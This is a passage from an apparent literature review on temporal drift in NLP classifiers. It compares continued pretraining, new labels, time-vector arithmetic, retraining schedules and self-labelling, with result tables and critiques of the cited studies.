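| Model and source of the newer data | Names in tweets | Sentiment of Amazon reviews | Subject of news articles |
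|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, new human labels | 1.14* | 4.70* | 9.37* |
| BERT, new unlabelled text | 0.84* | 1.43* | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa, new human labels | 1.39* | 2.49* | 5.83* |
| RoBERTa, new unlabelled text | −0.84* | 0.25* | −1.34 |

With BERT, the three-step method recovered most of the small gain available on names and about 30 percent of the gain on sentiment, but none of the gain on news articles, where new labels help most. With RoBERTa, it made performance on names significantly worse. One possible reason is that RoBERTa's pretraining text includes news up to February 2019, so a few thousand more tweets might add little and disrupt what the model had already learned. Agarwal and Nenkova conclude that the method is unsuitable for temporal adaptation. They add that they would have concluded that it works well if they had tested names only on the 2019 tweets.

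### Models that already cover the test period

The *TimeLMs* (2022) series provides downloadable models that have already had continued pretraining. It starts from RoBERTa, adds 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019, and then adds 4.2 million more every quarter. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) uses five of these models and five others to test whether newer pretraining text makes a model less dependent on newer labels. If it does, models whose pretraining text covers the test period should gain less from including labelled data from that period.

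Ushio and Camacho-Collados compared four models whose pretraining data covers the test period with six whose data does not, on the three tasks where the ten models differ in this way. If recent pretraining text closed the gap, the covering models should gain less from newer labels. They did so only for recognising names, where they gained 3.5 percent and the others 3.8 percent, a difference of 0.3 percentage points. For working out which entity a name refers to, the covering models gained 2.1 percent and the others 1.9 percent, and for classifying topics 2.0 and 0.6 percent. Ushio and Camacho-Collados conclude that adding text from the test period to the pretraining data does not reliably solve the problem.

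This comparison measures the gain from newer labels, so it would not detect a benefit that recent text gave equally to models finetuned on old and new labels. The groups also differ in more than dates, since the six models without coverage include two versions of RoBERTa with no additional training on tweets. The comparison is good evidence that recent text doesn't replace recent labels, but weaker evidence that recent text is useless.

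### Where recent text has helped

The best evidence for the method on a downstream task comes from *Lifelong Pretraining* (2021), which describes updating a model on tweets from successive periods between 2014 and 2020, then finetuning it to predict hashtags and emojis. A model updated on the whole sequence and finetuned on 2014 data could do better on 2020 data than one whose extra tweets all came from 2014. Updating on a similar sequence of research papers did not improve results on the newest papers. *Lifelong Pretraining* attributes this difference to tweets from different years being more alike than the research papers, which makes it easier to carry knowledge over.

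The choice of task may matter as much. When the label is a hashtag, unlabelled tweets that keep their hashtags already contain it, so a model learning to predict the next word also learns which hashtags go with which text. Unlabelled tweets don't pair text with the author's party in this way. This would fit another of Röttger and Pierrehumbert's expectations, that the method should work better when the pretraining task resembles the final task.

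Thomas and colleagues tested models on the year after their newest text, which is closer to ordinary use than Luu and colleagues' setup, where the recent text came from the test period itself. They continued pretraining their 411-million-parameter models on biomedical abstracts from PubMed, or on arXiv papers, from one year at a time. At every cutoff, text from the current year gave better results than text five years old. The newest year was always the best choice for PubMed, but only in 12 of 18 cases for arXiv. Choosing the arXiv year whose model did best on current papers, instead of always choosing the newest year, reduced the average shortfall from the best possible choice on the next year's papers by 87 percent.

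These results are based on perplexity, so they measure how well a model predicts the next year's text. Röttger and Pierrehumbert's experiment suggests that a classifier might not benefit too. Thomas and colleagues also report how often recent text did better, but not by how much. They say they trained on 1.6 million tokens, which would be fewer than two parameter updates at their stated batch size, so either the batches were smaller or the figure is a mistake.

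Continued pretraining on recent text reliably improves the prediction of recent text and helps with tasks that closely resemble such prediction. But according to Öncel and colleagues, Luu and colleagues found that it achieves only a fraction of the gain from finetuning on data from the target period.

### When there is no recent text to use

Pramanick, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises*, study events that last days or weeks, and argue that these leave too little text and time for continued pretraining on recent data. They say that Luu and colleagues proved recent unlabelled text to be beneficial, which is more than Luu and colleagues claim. In their own experiments, they continue BERT's pretraining on the older tweets they already have for finetuning, so they do not test recent text.

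Pramanick and colleagues' largest dataset has about 22,000 tweets from 17 days around Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and the task is to decide whether a tweet is relevant to the storm. BERT had an F1 of 81.2 when trained on the first half of the period and tested on the second, against 87.7 when its training tweets came from both halves. Continued pretraining on the older tweets raised the lower score to 81.8. When they also put the date at the start of each tweet, the score fell to 70.5.

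An adversarial method did better. Pramanick and colleagues added a second output layer that predicts when each tweet was written, and reversed its training signal before it reached the rest of the model. This pushed the model towards representations from which the date is hard to recover. A classifier built on them should rely less on clues specific to one phase of the storm. The method raised the score to 82.5, or to 83.4 when combined with continued pretraining, recovering about a third of the loss. On two collections of smaller datasets, the adversarial method without continued pretraining beat plain BERT in only 10 of 26 events in one and 4 of 19 in the other. Pramanick and colleagues attribute this to the small size of most of the datasets and to the use of keyword searches to collect the tweets.

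## How far does finetuning on labelled data from the target period go, and what does it cost?

Finetuning on labelled data from the target period recovers most of the performance lost to a time gap, and far more than continued pretraining does. But the benefit is temporary, because the new labels immediately start to become outdated, and keeping up means paying for more. Finetuning on new data also lowers scores on older text. If older labels are already available, training on all the data with the newest examples last usually works better than discarding them.

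### What new labels repair

Unlike unlabelled text, recent labelled data shows how common each label is now and which texts it now goes with. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the titles of research papers. Papers about attacking neural networks used to belong mostly to computer security, but later ones increasingly belong to machine learning.

Wild-Time is a benchmark of tasks whose data change over time, and two of them use text. Yao and colleagues finetuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to sort HuffPost headlines into 11 news sections and arXiv paper titles into 172 subject categories. The model trained on headlines from 2012 to 2015 had an accuracy of 79.4 percent on held-out headlines from those years and 70.4 percent on headlines from 2016 to 2018. The model trained on paper titles up to 2016 had an accuracy of 53.8 percent on held-out titles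 from that period and 45.9 percent on later ones.

When Yao and colleagues added labelled examples from the later years to the training data, accuracy on those years rose to 78.1 percent for headlines and 52.1 percent for titles. So most of the drop came from the time gap, since accuracy would have stayed low if the later examples were simply harder. The recovery may be overstated, because their description of the merged training data doesn't mention leaving out the test examples. The drops are also near the top of what one should expect, because the benchmark includes only datasets with a substantial drop, and for each task Yao and colleagues tried several dividing dates and kept the one with the largest gap in accuracy.

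New labels do more than correct the label proportions, because the wording that goes with each label can also change. *ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) compared the vocabulary of older and newer training documents with that of the test documents in collections of laws and court cases. The newer half was closer to the test set, even among documents with the same label. For EU laws sorted into 127 subjects, the divergence within labels was 0.41 for the older half and 0.32 for the newer one, where 0 means identical vocabularies.

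### Can robust training replace new labels?

Yao and colleagues also tested ten alternatives to plain training on the two text tasks, all without labels from the test years. On headlines, every alternative scored within about a point of plain training, a smaller difference than the standard deviation of plain training's score (1.15 points).

Results on paper titles varied widely by method. Three methods that treat spans of years as separate groups, and push the model towards whatever works in all of them, scored between 3.6 and 10.2 points below plain training. Santosh and colleagues saw similarly poor results on most of their legal tasks and suggest that these methods suppress the changes that a classifier needs to follow. The adversarial method that Pramanick and colleagues used on hurricane tweets uses the same principle but did help, perhaps because the meaning of "relevant to the storm"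 changes little in 17 days.

On paper titles, five methods beat plain training. Four of them finetune the model on one year after another, ending with the newest labelled titles, and they gained 4.3 to 4.5 points. The fifth, which blends pairs of training examples that share a label, gained 1.9 points. Yao and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the order of training, which biases the model towards recent years. The same four methods gained nothing on headlines.

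### Recent labels only, or all labels so far

Thomas and colleagues measured how much recent training examples help when the number of labels is fixed. Their data are 132,103 descriptions of software flaws from the National Vulnerability Database, published from 2017 to 2025. Each label gives the flaw's root cause, chosen from a standard list of weaknesses, and assigning it takes a security expert's time. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, on a fixed number of these descriptions, drawn either evenly from all earlier years or only from the most recent of those years. Then they tested the model on the following year.

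Sampling only the latest year gave better results in all 20 combinations of test year (2022 to 2025) and budget, by 2.63 percentage points on average over five random seeds. This is good evidence that experts should label the most recent descriptions next. The setup is also closer to ordinary use than most experiments, since the labels always come from before the test year. But both conditions have the same number of labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether to discard existing old labels.

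Santosh and colleagues separated the effect of the training data's date from the effect of its quantity. They sorted each training set by date, trained one model on the older half, one on the newer half and one on everything, and tested all three on later documents. They also trained models on one period after another in chronological order, with and without replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier periods into each new round. The table gives micro-F1.

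| Task | Older half | Newer half | All labels, shuffled | All labels, in order | In order, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK laws, 18 topics | 78.3 | 79.3 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 83.8 |
| UK laws, 69 topics | 67.3 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| EU laws, 21 subjects | 72.2 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| EU laws, 127 subjects | 59.3 | 64.6 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Human rights cases, articles violated | 62.9 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 65.9 | 68.6 |
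| Human rights cases, articles alleged | 70.5 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| Mean | 68.4 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 |

Replacing the older half with the newer half adds 3.2 points on average, which is the effect of date alone. Adding the older half back, which doubles the data, adds another 1.6 points. Both gains appear on all six tasks, and this consistency matters more than the size of any one gain because scores vary between runs by up to about 3.5 points. On these tasks, old labels are therefore less useful than new ones, but including them still improves scores.

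Training in chronological order helped on three tasks and hurt slightly on the other three. Santosh and colleagues think the model overfits to the most recent documents. Replay fixed most of this and beat shuffled training on five of the six tasks.

The largest gain from chronological training comes from finance. In *Predict the Future from the Past?*, Guo, Hu and Yang (2023) used 418,893 posts written between 2014 and 2016 on StockTwits, a social network for investors. Users mark their own posts as bullish or bearish, so the labels cost nothing. For each month, Guo and colleagues trained models in three ways and tested them on the next month's posts. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over 35 months.

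| Model | All months so far | Latest month only | Last month's model, updated on the latest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.2 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| RoBERTa | 68.9 | 70.3 | 77.9 |
| FinBERT (pretrained on financial text) | 63.9 | 65.6 | 73.3 |
| LSTM (a small network without pretraining) | 71.0 | 62.2 | – |

The three pretrained models did slightly better when trained on the latest month alone than on all months together, but this result is suspicious. On held-out posts from the latest month, BERT scored 72.5 when trained on that month alone and only 67.4 when trained on all months. Adding more posts should not lower the score by five points, so the pooled training may have stopped too early or used unsuitable settings. The LSTM, which learns only from the labelled posts, did nearly nine points better with all months than with the latest month alone.

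Updating last month's model beat both alternatives by 7 to 10 points. Guo and colleagues say this strategy fails to generalize, because its score drops 3.3 points between the training month and the next, compared with 1.2 for BERT trained on all months. But an investor needs the highest score on next month's posts, and updating clearly achieves that.

*Drift Happens* (2026) and others treat the model trained on all data up to a given date as the best obtainable from the data then available. Results on paper titles, UK laws and investor posts suggest that the order of the data also matters, and that a model trained on a shuffled pool can score several points lower than one trained on the same data in a better order.

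The choice of which recent examples to label also matters. *Mitigating Temporal-Drift* (2021) finetunes a name-recognition model on one year of tweets after another, with the same number of new examples each time. Scores rose as the training years approached the target year, and they were always higher with tweets containing trending phrases than with random tweets. Each model starts from the previous one, so the total number of labels also grows, and the rise isn't due to date alone. The comparison between trending and random tweets doesn't have this problem, because both use the same number of labels.

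### What happens to older periods

Fitting a model more closely to recent data makes it fit older data less well, as happened with GPT-2 on the 2015 political tweets. The effect appears even with a gap of one year. *Named Entity Recognition in Twitter* (2022) started with a training set of tweets from before the 2021 test period, then replaced some of them with labelled 2021 tweets, keeping the total constant. Scores on 2021 tweets generally rose for all the language models, and scores on 2020 tweets fell because fewer training examples came from 2020.

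In an appendix, Nylund and colleagues tracked this trade-off by finetuning the smallest T5 on the political tweets one month at a time, in order, and testing it on every year along the way. The score on each year's tweets peaked after the last month of that year and then gradually declined. The average over all years stopped rising once training reached the end of 2018, so later months helped with later tweets about as much as they hurt on earlier ones. When they trained the same model to predict news text, perplexity kept improving for every year, though more slowly for the earlier years. News from 2016 evidently still helps a model predict news from 2012, but a party classifier trained on tweets from 2020 can learn something that was false in 2015.

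Whether performance on older documents matters depends on the use. Santosh and colleagues test only on later documents, because they see little practical need for good performance on past ones. That is reasonable for a tool that sorts new legislation. But a political scientist measuring how the parties' language changed between 2015 and 2020 needs a classifier equally reliable in every year, or its errors would look like historical change.

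New labels also become less useful quickly. In the StockTwits data, BERT finetuned on a single month averaged 72.5 on held-out posts from that month and 67.8 on posts from the next. The two averages share 34 of their 35 test months, so differences in difficulty between months can explain little of the drop. Some of it may come from having the same users in the training and test data for a given month, which would inflate the first score.

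The scores that Luu and colleagues report for target-period finetuning are an upper bound on what to expect in practice. By the time annotators have labelled a period's text, much of that period is over, and the model is then used on text from the next one.

### Time vectors

Nylund and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to move a classifier through time, by arithmetic on its parameters. Let θ(pre) be the parameters of the pretrained model and θ(t) the parameters after finetuning on data from year t. The time vector for that year is the difference:

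τ(t) = θ(t) − θ(pre)

A time vector records how much finetuning on one year's data changed each of a model's parameters. Time vectors extend the task vectors of Ilharco and colleagues, who added and subtracted such differences to change what a model can do. Vectors from nearby years point in similar directions. For summarization and political tweets, the similarity of two years' vectors correlated with how well one year's model did on the other year's data, at between 0.63 and 0.67.

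To get a model for a year without labelled data that lies between two years with it, they mix the two vectors:

θ(between) = θ(pre) + α × τ(old) + (1 − α) × τ(new)

The weights α and 1 − α sum to one, so θ(pre) cancels out, and the result is a weighted average of the two finetuned models that needs no further training. The table shows scores for the three-billion-parameter T5, averaged over the years between the first and last.

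| Model | Predicting news text (perplexity, lower is better) | News summary (ROUGE-L) | Party, from a tweet (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned on the first year | 13.92 | 38.56 | 68.86 |
| Finetuned on the last year | 13.84 | 35.09 | 69.67 |
| Equal mix of the two | 13.77 | 38.86 | 77.65 |
| Best mix for each test year | 13.75 | 40.11 | 79.41 |
| Finetuned on the test year | 13.65 | 42.36 | 83.41 |

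On political tweets, an equal mix of the 2015 and 2020 models scores 8 points higher than the better of the two, which is more than half the gain that labels from the test year would bring. On summarization, it gains 0.3 of the 3.8 points that such labels would bring. The best mixes beat the equal mix on all three tasks, but finding the best mixing weight α for a year takes labelled data from that year, so the equal mix is the fairer measure.

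Filling in missing years is useful for an archive with gaps. A company has to deal with the years after its last labels, and for that Nylund and colleagues use an analogy. Suppose they have labelled tweets only from 2015 but unlabelled tweets from both 2015 and 2020. They finetune T5 on each set of unlabelled tweets as a language model, and take the difference between the two resulting vectors as the direction in which Twitter's language moved. They then add this to the vector of the 2015 classifier:

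τ(2020) ≈ α₁ × τ(2015, labelled) + α₂ × τ(2020, text) − α₃ × τ(2015, text)

The method improved scores on later years for both political tweets and summaries, and the gain grew with the distance from the starting year. But it is unreliable with smaller models. On political tweets, the smallest T5 did not improve at all, and T5-large did worse than the unchanged 2015 classifier on 2016 and 2017 but better on 2019 and 2020.

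There are two reasons to doubt that the gains are as large as reported. For each target year, Nylund and colleagues tried all 324 combinations of the three multipliers and reported the best one. Choosing multipliers this way requires labelled examples from the target year, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. They also found that changing only α₁, with no newer text involved, improved scores on many tasks, so part of the gain does not come from moving the model through time. The full analogy still generally did best, especially over long gaps.

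Time vector arithmetic also fails to produce one model that does well on all years. Nylund and colleagues averaged the smallest T5's time vectors for every year. On political tweets, the resulting model had a mean score of 60.8 across the years, ten points below the best model finetuned on a single year. Including a vector in the average only if it improved the score raised this to 72.0. Ordinary finetuning on labelled data from all years, shuffled together, reached 78.5.

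### When to pay for new labels

Luu and colleagues note that labelled data can be expensive and suggest that future work weigh the cost of new labels against the gain. They also warn that some labels depend on when the annotator assigns them. A person who judges today whether an old post was controversial may apply today's norms, so relabelling old text may not reproduce its original labels.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a simple decision rule:

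Retrain when P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

P(shift), or P, is the probability that the data have really changed. The churn cost, C, covers the computing needed to retrain and the risk that the new model is worse somewhere, plus annotators' pay for a text classifier. The bias cost, B, is the cost of the errors an outdated model makes until it is replaced. If retraining costs the same whether or not the data have shifted, and removes the errors completely, it is cheaper than waiting when P × B is greater than C. For example, if labels and retraining cost $10,000 and errors would cost an expected $40,000 if the data have shifted, retraining is cheaper once P passes 25 percent. If new labels would remove only half of the errors, the threshold doubles to 50 percent.

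The rule suits sudden changes, such as a new policy or a crisis. On political tweets there is little doubt that the data are shifting, and the question is how often to relabel. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues for minimizing the total cost of retraining and mistakes over a chosen period, where the usual approach is to retrain whenever a detector reports a large enough shift. For a steady loss this is easy to work out. Suppose each batch of labels costs C, and each month of age adds d to the monthly cost of errors. Relabelling every T months then costs C/T + dT/2 a month on average, which is lowest at

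T = √(2C/d)

If a batch costs $10,000 and d is $200, the best interval is ten months. The best labelling frequency grows with the square root of d, so tasks differ less in how often they need new labels than they do in d. Luu and colleagues' TD score for party classification is eight times their score for classifying names, so with equal costs the party classifier would need new labels a little under three times as often.

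*When to Retrain* (2026) notes that the outdated model keeps making predictions until the new one is ready, which can take a long time when humans label the data. The paper also reports that production systems commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because there is little evidence about when more sophisticated policies work better. When performance declines steadily, a fixed schedule is the right policy if the interval is sensible.

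It is harder to tell when to label new data. Guo and colleagues measured how much the link between words and sentiment changed from one month to the next, and compared this with the drop in each model's score. The correlation was 0.39 for BERT, 0.35 for RoBERTa and 0.28 for FinBERT, so larger changes were only loosely associated with larger drops. Calculating their measure also requires the new month's labels, so it can't be used to decide whether to buy them. Monitoring the classifier's score isn't enough either, as the rising scores on Amazon reviews showed.

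Testing on a small labelled sample from the latest period would answer the question more directly. Thomas and colleagues tested this approach on a related choice, whether to pretrain on all text up to a date or only on the last five years of it. Across web text, biomedical abstracts and research papers, the option that did better on the most recent year's data also did better on the next year's in 97 percent of cases. On web text, a five-year-old test set picked the better option only 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. On the abstracts and papers, old test sets remained about as useful as new ones.

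## Can a model label the recent data itself?

An older model can label recent data itself if it still labels most of the new text correctly, but training on those labels usually brings only a small gain. It avoids paying annotators, who are a large part of the cost of finetuning on data from the target period. Agarwal and Nenkova found that self-labelling raised scores on all three tasks they tried, by one to just over two points. Two other groups repeated the method on different data and gained almost nothing. Self-labelling should fail where the correct label for the same text has changed over time.

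### The method and its results

For names in tweets, Agarwal and Nenkova's procedure has four steps:

1. Finetune a model on 1,600 human-labelled tweets from 2014, and hold back the other 400 from that year.
2. Use this model to label all 2,000 tweets from a later year, say 2017.
3. Finetune a second model on the 1,600 old tweets with their human labels and the 2,000 newer tweets with their machine labels.
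4. Decide when to stop training by the score on the 400 held-back tweets from 2014, because the machine labels are too noisy to judge a model by.

The table compares the resulting adaptation scores with those for new human labels, which replace the old labels instead of adding to them. Every score differs significantly from zero.

| Model and source of the newer labels | Names in tweets | Sentiment of Amazon reviews | Subject of news articles |
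|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, new human labels | 1.14 | 4.70 | 9.37 |
| BERT, self-labelling | 2.27 | 1.56 | 1.14 |
| RoBERTa, new human labels | 1.39 | 2.49 | 5.83 |
| RoBERTa, self-labelling | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

Self-labelling gives steadier results than continued pretraining on the same small amounts of text, which made RoBERTa worse at finding names. But the gains from self-labelling are hardly larger where old labels hurt performance more. On sentiment, it recovered a third of the gain from new human labels for BERT and a little over half for RoBERTa. On news articles, where old labels hurt performance most, it recovered 12 percent for BERT and 17 percent for RoBERTa.

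Agarwal and Nenkova conclude that on names self-labelling beats even new human annotation, but the two training sets they compared differ in size. The self-labelled set has 3,600 tweets, 1,600 of them with the old human labels, while the model trained on new human labels saw only 1,600 tweets. A model trained on both the old and the new human labels did better than the self-labelled one. The result therefore shows that on a very small dataset, old human labels plus new machine labels can be more useful than new human labels alone, but not that machine labels are as good as human ones. For RoBERTa, the advantage of self-labelling over new human labels is also only 0.4 points, less than the spread of its human-label score across three training runs.

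With BERT, about 500 machine-labelled tweets, a quarter of the set, were enough to beat the new human labels.

Agarwal and Nenkova don't report what happens when the old model labels more tweets from its own period. Without that control, some of the gain on names could come from having more tweets of any date.

### When the old model's labels help

The second model can learn a new name when the first one infers its label from the surrounding words. This works even if the first model makes some mistakes, provided they are scattered. If the first model labels the name correctly in fifteen tweets out of twenty, the second will mostly learn the right label, but if it makes the same mistake in fifteen, the second will learn that mistake.

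*Named Entity Recognition in Twitter* tested which of these happens. It finetuned RoBERTa on 4,616 human-labelled tweets from September 2019 to August 2020, with seven types of name instead of three, then used the model to label roughly 90,000 more tweets from that year and about as many from the next. The machine-labelled tweets from the first year are the control missing from the earlier experiment. On test tweets from the second year, micro-F1 was 64.8 with the human labels alone, 64.7 after adding the older machine-labelled tweets and 64.3 after adding the newer ones. There was little to gain, though, since further finetuning on human labels from the second year raised the score only to 66.0.

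A follow-up analysis took the names that RoBERTa had mislabelled in the test tweets and counted the labels it had given the same names in the machine-labelled tweets. The most frequent label was usually the same wrong one, whatever the surrounding words and whether the tweets were written close to the test tweet or long before or after it. The correct label generally came second. Training on these tweets therefore mostly repeats the original errors, though a better way of selecting them might still help.

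The paper suggests that the time shift in its data is harder to overcome than the one in Agarwal and Nenkova's tweets from 2014 to 2019. One reason may be that all the paper's tweets are newer than RoBERTa's pretraining text, which therefore lacks many of the names in them, whereas almost all of Agarwal and Nenkova's tweets fall within the period that text covers.

*Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (Liu, Han and Huang, 2026) applies the same method over much longer gaps. The datasets are hospital discharge notes (labels from 2008–2010, test notes from 2017–2019), EU laws (1958–1985 and 2011–2016) and abstracts of computer science papers (1991–2010 and 2021–2025). Each document can have several labels, such as the conditions a patient was treated for. The table gives micro-F1 on the newest period, averaged over three runs.

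| Training | Hospital notes | EU laws | Paper abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old human labels | 52.9 | 64.5 | 45.9 |
| Old human labels and self-labelled new text | 52.3 | 62.4 | 46.0 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 64.0 | 73.7 | 61.6 |
| Target-period labels | 76.7 | 86.1 | 72.2 |

Each of the three collections had a gap of more than 20 points, and self-labelling recovered none of it. One likely reason is that the old model leaves out labels. It was not confident enough to assign any label to roughly a quarter of the new documents in each collection. If those documents go into the second training set unlabelled, they become examples to which no label applies. The results on EU laws fit this explanation, since recall fell from 56.9 to 54.2 percent while precision rose by about a point.

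Liu and colleagues keep the human labels and change which documents the model trains on. For each new document that looks unlike the old ones, they retrieve the three most similar old documents, swap in synonyms for terms whose usage may have changed, and continue finetuning on the edited documents. For the laws and abstracts, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplies some of the synonyms but doesn't assign labels. This method recovered between 43 and 60 percent of the gap. Most of the gain remained without the synonyms, so it comes mainly from choosing old examples that resemble the new text. Those examples still have their old labels, so the method shares the main limitation of self-labelling. Liu and colleagues say it does not deal with changes in what a label means.

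### Small steps and large ones

In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) worked out when an old model can successfully label newer data. In their method, gradual self-training, a model trained on human labels from the first period labels the data from the second. A new model trained on those machine labels then labels the third period, and so on.

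Suppose a classifier reduces each document to one number. In the first year, class A documents are at −1, class B documents are at +1, and the classifier puts its boundary at 0. Both classes move up by 0.6 every year.

After one year the classes are at −0.4 and 1.6. The old boundary at 0 still separates them, so the machine labels are all correct, and a new classifier trained on them puts its boundary halfway between the classes, at 0.6. After two years the classes are at 0.2 and 2.2, and the new boundary still separates them. The original classifier would put both classes in B. Training directly on its labels for the second year could not fix this, because it would mislabel every example of class A.

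The general result rests on four assumptions:

- In every period, some linear classifier separates most of the data with room to spare. It can be a different classifier each time, so the link between text and label may change, but only gradually.
- Between one period and the next, the examples of each class move by at most a distance ρ, which is smaller than the margin 1/R, the distance that the classifier tries to keep between the boundary and the data.
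- The proportions of the labels stay the same.
- The data are not too spread out (their average squared size is at most B²).

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, one step of self-training on n unlabelled examples gives

L(new) ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × L(old) + α* + (4BR + √(2 log(2/δ)))/√n

L(old) is the old model's loss on the old period, and L(new) is the new model's loss on the new period. The loss for each example is 1 if the predicted label is wrong, 0 if it is right by a comfortable margin, and between 0 and 1 if it is right by a small margin. α* is the loss of the best possible classifier for the new period. The last term shrinks as the amount of unlabelled text grows.

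Over T steps the loss is at most β^(T+1) times the starting loss plus a sampling term, where β = 2/(1 − ρR). Since β is at least 2, the guarantee weakens quickly. If each step shifts the data by a fifth of the margin, β is 2.5, and after four steps a starting loss of 0.1 percent can grow to about 10 percent. A starting loss of 1 percent can grow to about 98 percent, so the bound is too weak to be useful. Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled text.

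Small steps are therefore better than one large step only when the whole change is too large for the margin. The guarantee for a single step no longer holds at ρR = 1, and splitting the change into shorter steps restores it. But if the whole change covers 0.8 of the margin, a single step multiplies the loss by at most 10, while four steps of 0.2 can each multiply it by 2.5, for a total of about 39.

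Kumar and colleagues tested the method by having a network classify photographs of American high school seniors by gender. Trained on 2,000 labelled pictures from 1905 to 1935, the network was 98 percent accurate on other pictures from those years but 75.3 percent accurate on pictures from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the newest pictures raised this to 76.9 percent. Self-training on a pool of the newest pictures and the 14,000 from the years between raised it to 78.9 percent, and using the same pictures in chronological order raised it to 83.8 percent.

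A classifier's predictions already match the labels it produces, so training on those labels need not change it unless regularization pushes it to widen its margin. When Kumar and colleagues turned regularization off, accuracy on the photographs fell by about six points. It also fell by two to three points when the new model trained on the old one's probabilities instead of definite labels.

Text may not change in the small steps that the theory assumes. When Kumar and colleagues rotated handwritten digits a little further at every stage, up to 60 degrees, gradual self-training reached 87.9 percent accuracy, against 33.0 percent for self-training directly on the fully rotated digits. When they instead mixed in a growing share of fully rotated digits, with no intermediate rotations, it reached only 33.5 percent. A new name or event in the news is probably more like the second case, since comments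 about it are not slightly altered versions of older comments.

Changes in label proportions and abrupt changes of meaning break the assumptions, and the political tweets have both. Kumar and colleagues also analyse data in which each class forms a round cloud of points. A good starting classifier can then remain the best possible one at every step, but only if the two clouds never come too close together. Otherwise, unlabelled data could look the same whether the classes had stayed in place or swapped. Something like this swap happened to complaints about the president when the presidency changed parties.

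Agarwal and Nenkova tested whether adding every intermediate year, which helped with the photographs, would also help with names. They had a model label all the tweets from the second year up to the target year and added them to the old human-labelled tweets. This neither improved nor lowered the score, even though most of the training set now had noisy machine labels. They could run the test only on names because the training sets for reviews and articles became too large.

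This doesn't contradict the theory. Agarwal and Nenkova describe pooling the labelled years rather than going through them in order, and pooling also helped much less with the photographs. RoBERTa also had little need for intermediate steps. The version finetuned on 2014 tweets did as well on 2018 tweets as on 2015 tweets, so its 2018 labels were probably no worse.

Kumar and colleagues show that even when the data have not shifted, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a similar problem in large models learning mathematics from their own answers. When the model supplied its own labels throughout, training came to reward agreement among its answers, even wrong ones. Taking the labels from a majority vote among a fixed starting model's answers kept training stable and gave comparable results. These experiments have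 no time gap, but they suggest that a developer should update the labelling model only when the data have shifted.

### Large models as labellers

A large language model can label text without being finetuned on old examples, so it need not inherit an old classifier's errors. *Collaborative Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on fake news, where every event brings new claims. RoBERTa, finetuned on the earlier events in two collections of tweets and tested on the later ones, was 71.4 percent accurate on Pheme and 64.4 percent on Twitter16. Three large language models, without finetuning or examples, were 50 to 58 percent accurate, which is little better than guessing.

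Combining a large model with RoBERTa worked better. The large model labels each later item using similar news articles from a search engine and background from Wikipedia, while RoBERTa labels it separately. If the labels match and RoBERTa's confidence is high, the item counts as clean. RoBERTa is then finetuned on the clean items, the large model uses them as examples, and both label the remaining items again. With Meta's Llama 3, accuracy rose by 7.4 points to 78.8 percent on Pheme and by 12.8 points to 77.2 percent on Twitter16.

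Agreement between the models can explain only a little of this gain. On its own, Llama 3 was right 53.5 percent of the time on Pheme. If its errors were independent of RoBERTa's, about 74 percent of the labels they agreed on would be correct, hardly better than RoBERTa alone. Much of the gain must therefore come from the retrieved articles and the confidence filter. The articles may weaken the test, because the Pheme events date from 2014 and 2015, and a search today could return reports written after the truth came out. Zhou and colleagues also give no score for a model finetuned on human labels from the later events, so we can't tell how much of the gap they closed.

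A follow-up, *Lifelong Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), brings back annotators to label a few items from each new event. These are items that are most unlike anything labelled before or for which the models' predictions are uncertain. The models label the rest.

Confidence is a less reliable filter when a classifier is trained on labels from a large model. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares classifiers of hate speech on TikTok trained on human labels and on labels from large models. Classifiers trained on the best large model's labels matched those trained on human labels in their balance of false alarms and missed cases. But between 11 and 30 percent of their errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with between 2 and 14 percent for classifiers trained on human labels. If such a classifier labeled the next period's text, more of its errors would pass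 a confidence threshold. The comparison has no time gap, so it doesn't measure how well large models label drifting data.

A large model can also write examples whose labels are certain. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) applies this to detecting AI-written text, where reliable labels don't exist for documents written after 2022 and older human writing resembles today's less and less. For each test year, a large model writes its own versions of human abstracts from that year. The detector learns from these AI-written abstracts and from an unlabelled mixture of human and AI text from the same year. From 2010 to 2020, its bias in estimating the share of AI text stayed stable, while the bias of detectors trained on fixed labels grew as they increasingly mistook recent human writing for AI text. On current text, the detectors trained on fixed labels estimated a rise in AI use more than three times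 as large as the adapted detector did.

This is the clearest success on a task where the meaning of the evidence changes over time, but it depends on producing examples of one class on demand. That isn't possible when classifying politicians' tweets by party, because only a Republican politician can write a tweet that certainly deserves the label Republican.

None of these experiments compares a large model's labelling of recent text with target-period finetuning on a task with a strong, measured change in the link between text and label. Fake news comes closest, since wording that marks a false report about one event may not mark one about the next, but Zhou and colleagues don't measure that change. The link probably also changes somewhat in the hospital notes, because coders labelled the older ones under an earlier edition of the disease classification and Liu and colleagues converted the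 codes automatically. A large model pretrained on text from after January 2017 might label the political tweets of 2020 much better than a classifier finetuned on those of 2015, but these studies did not test this.

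## Do today's large language models lose accuracy on newer material?

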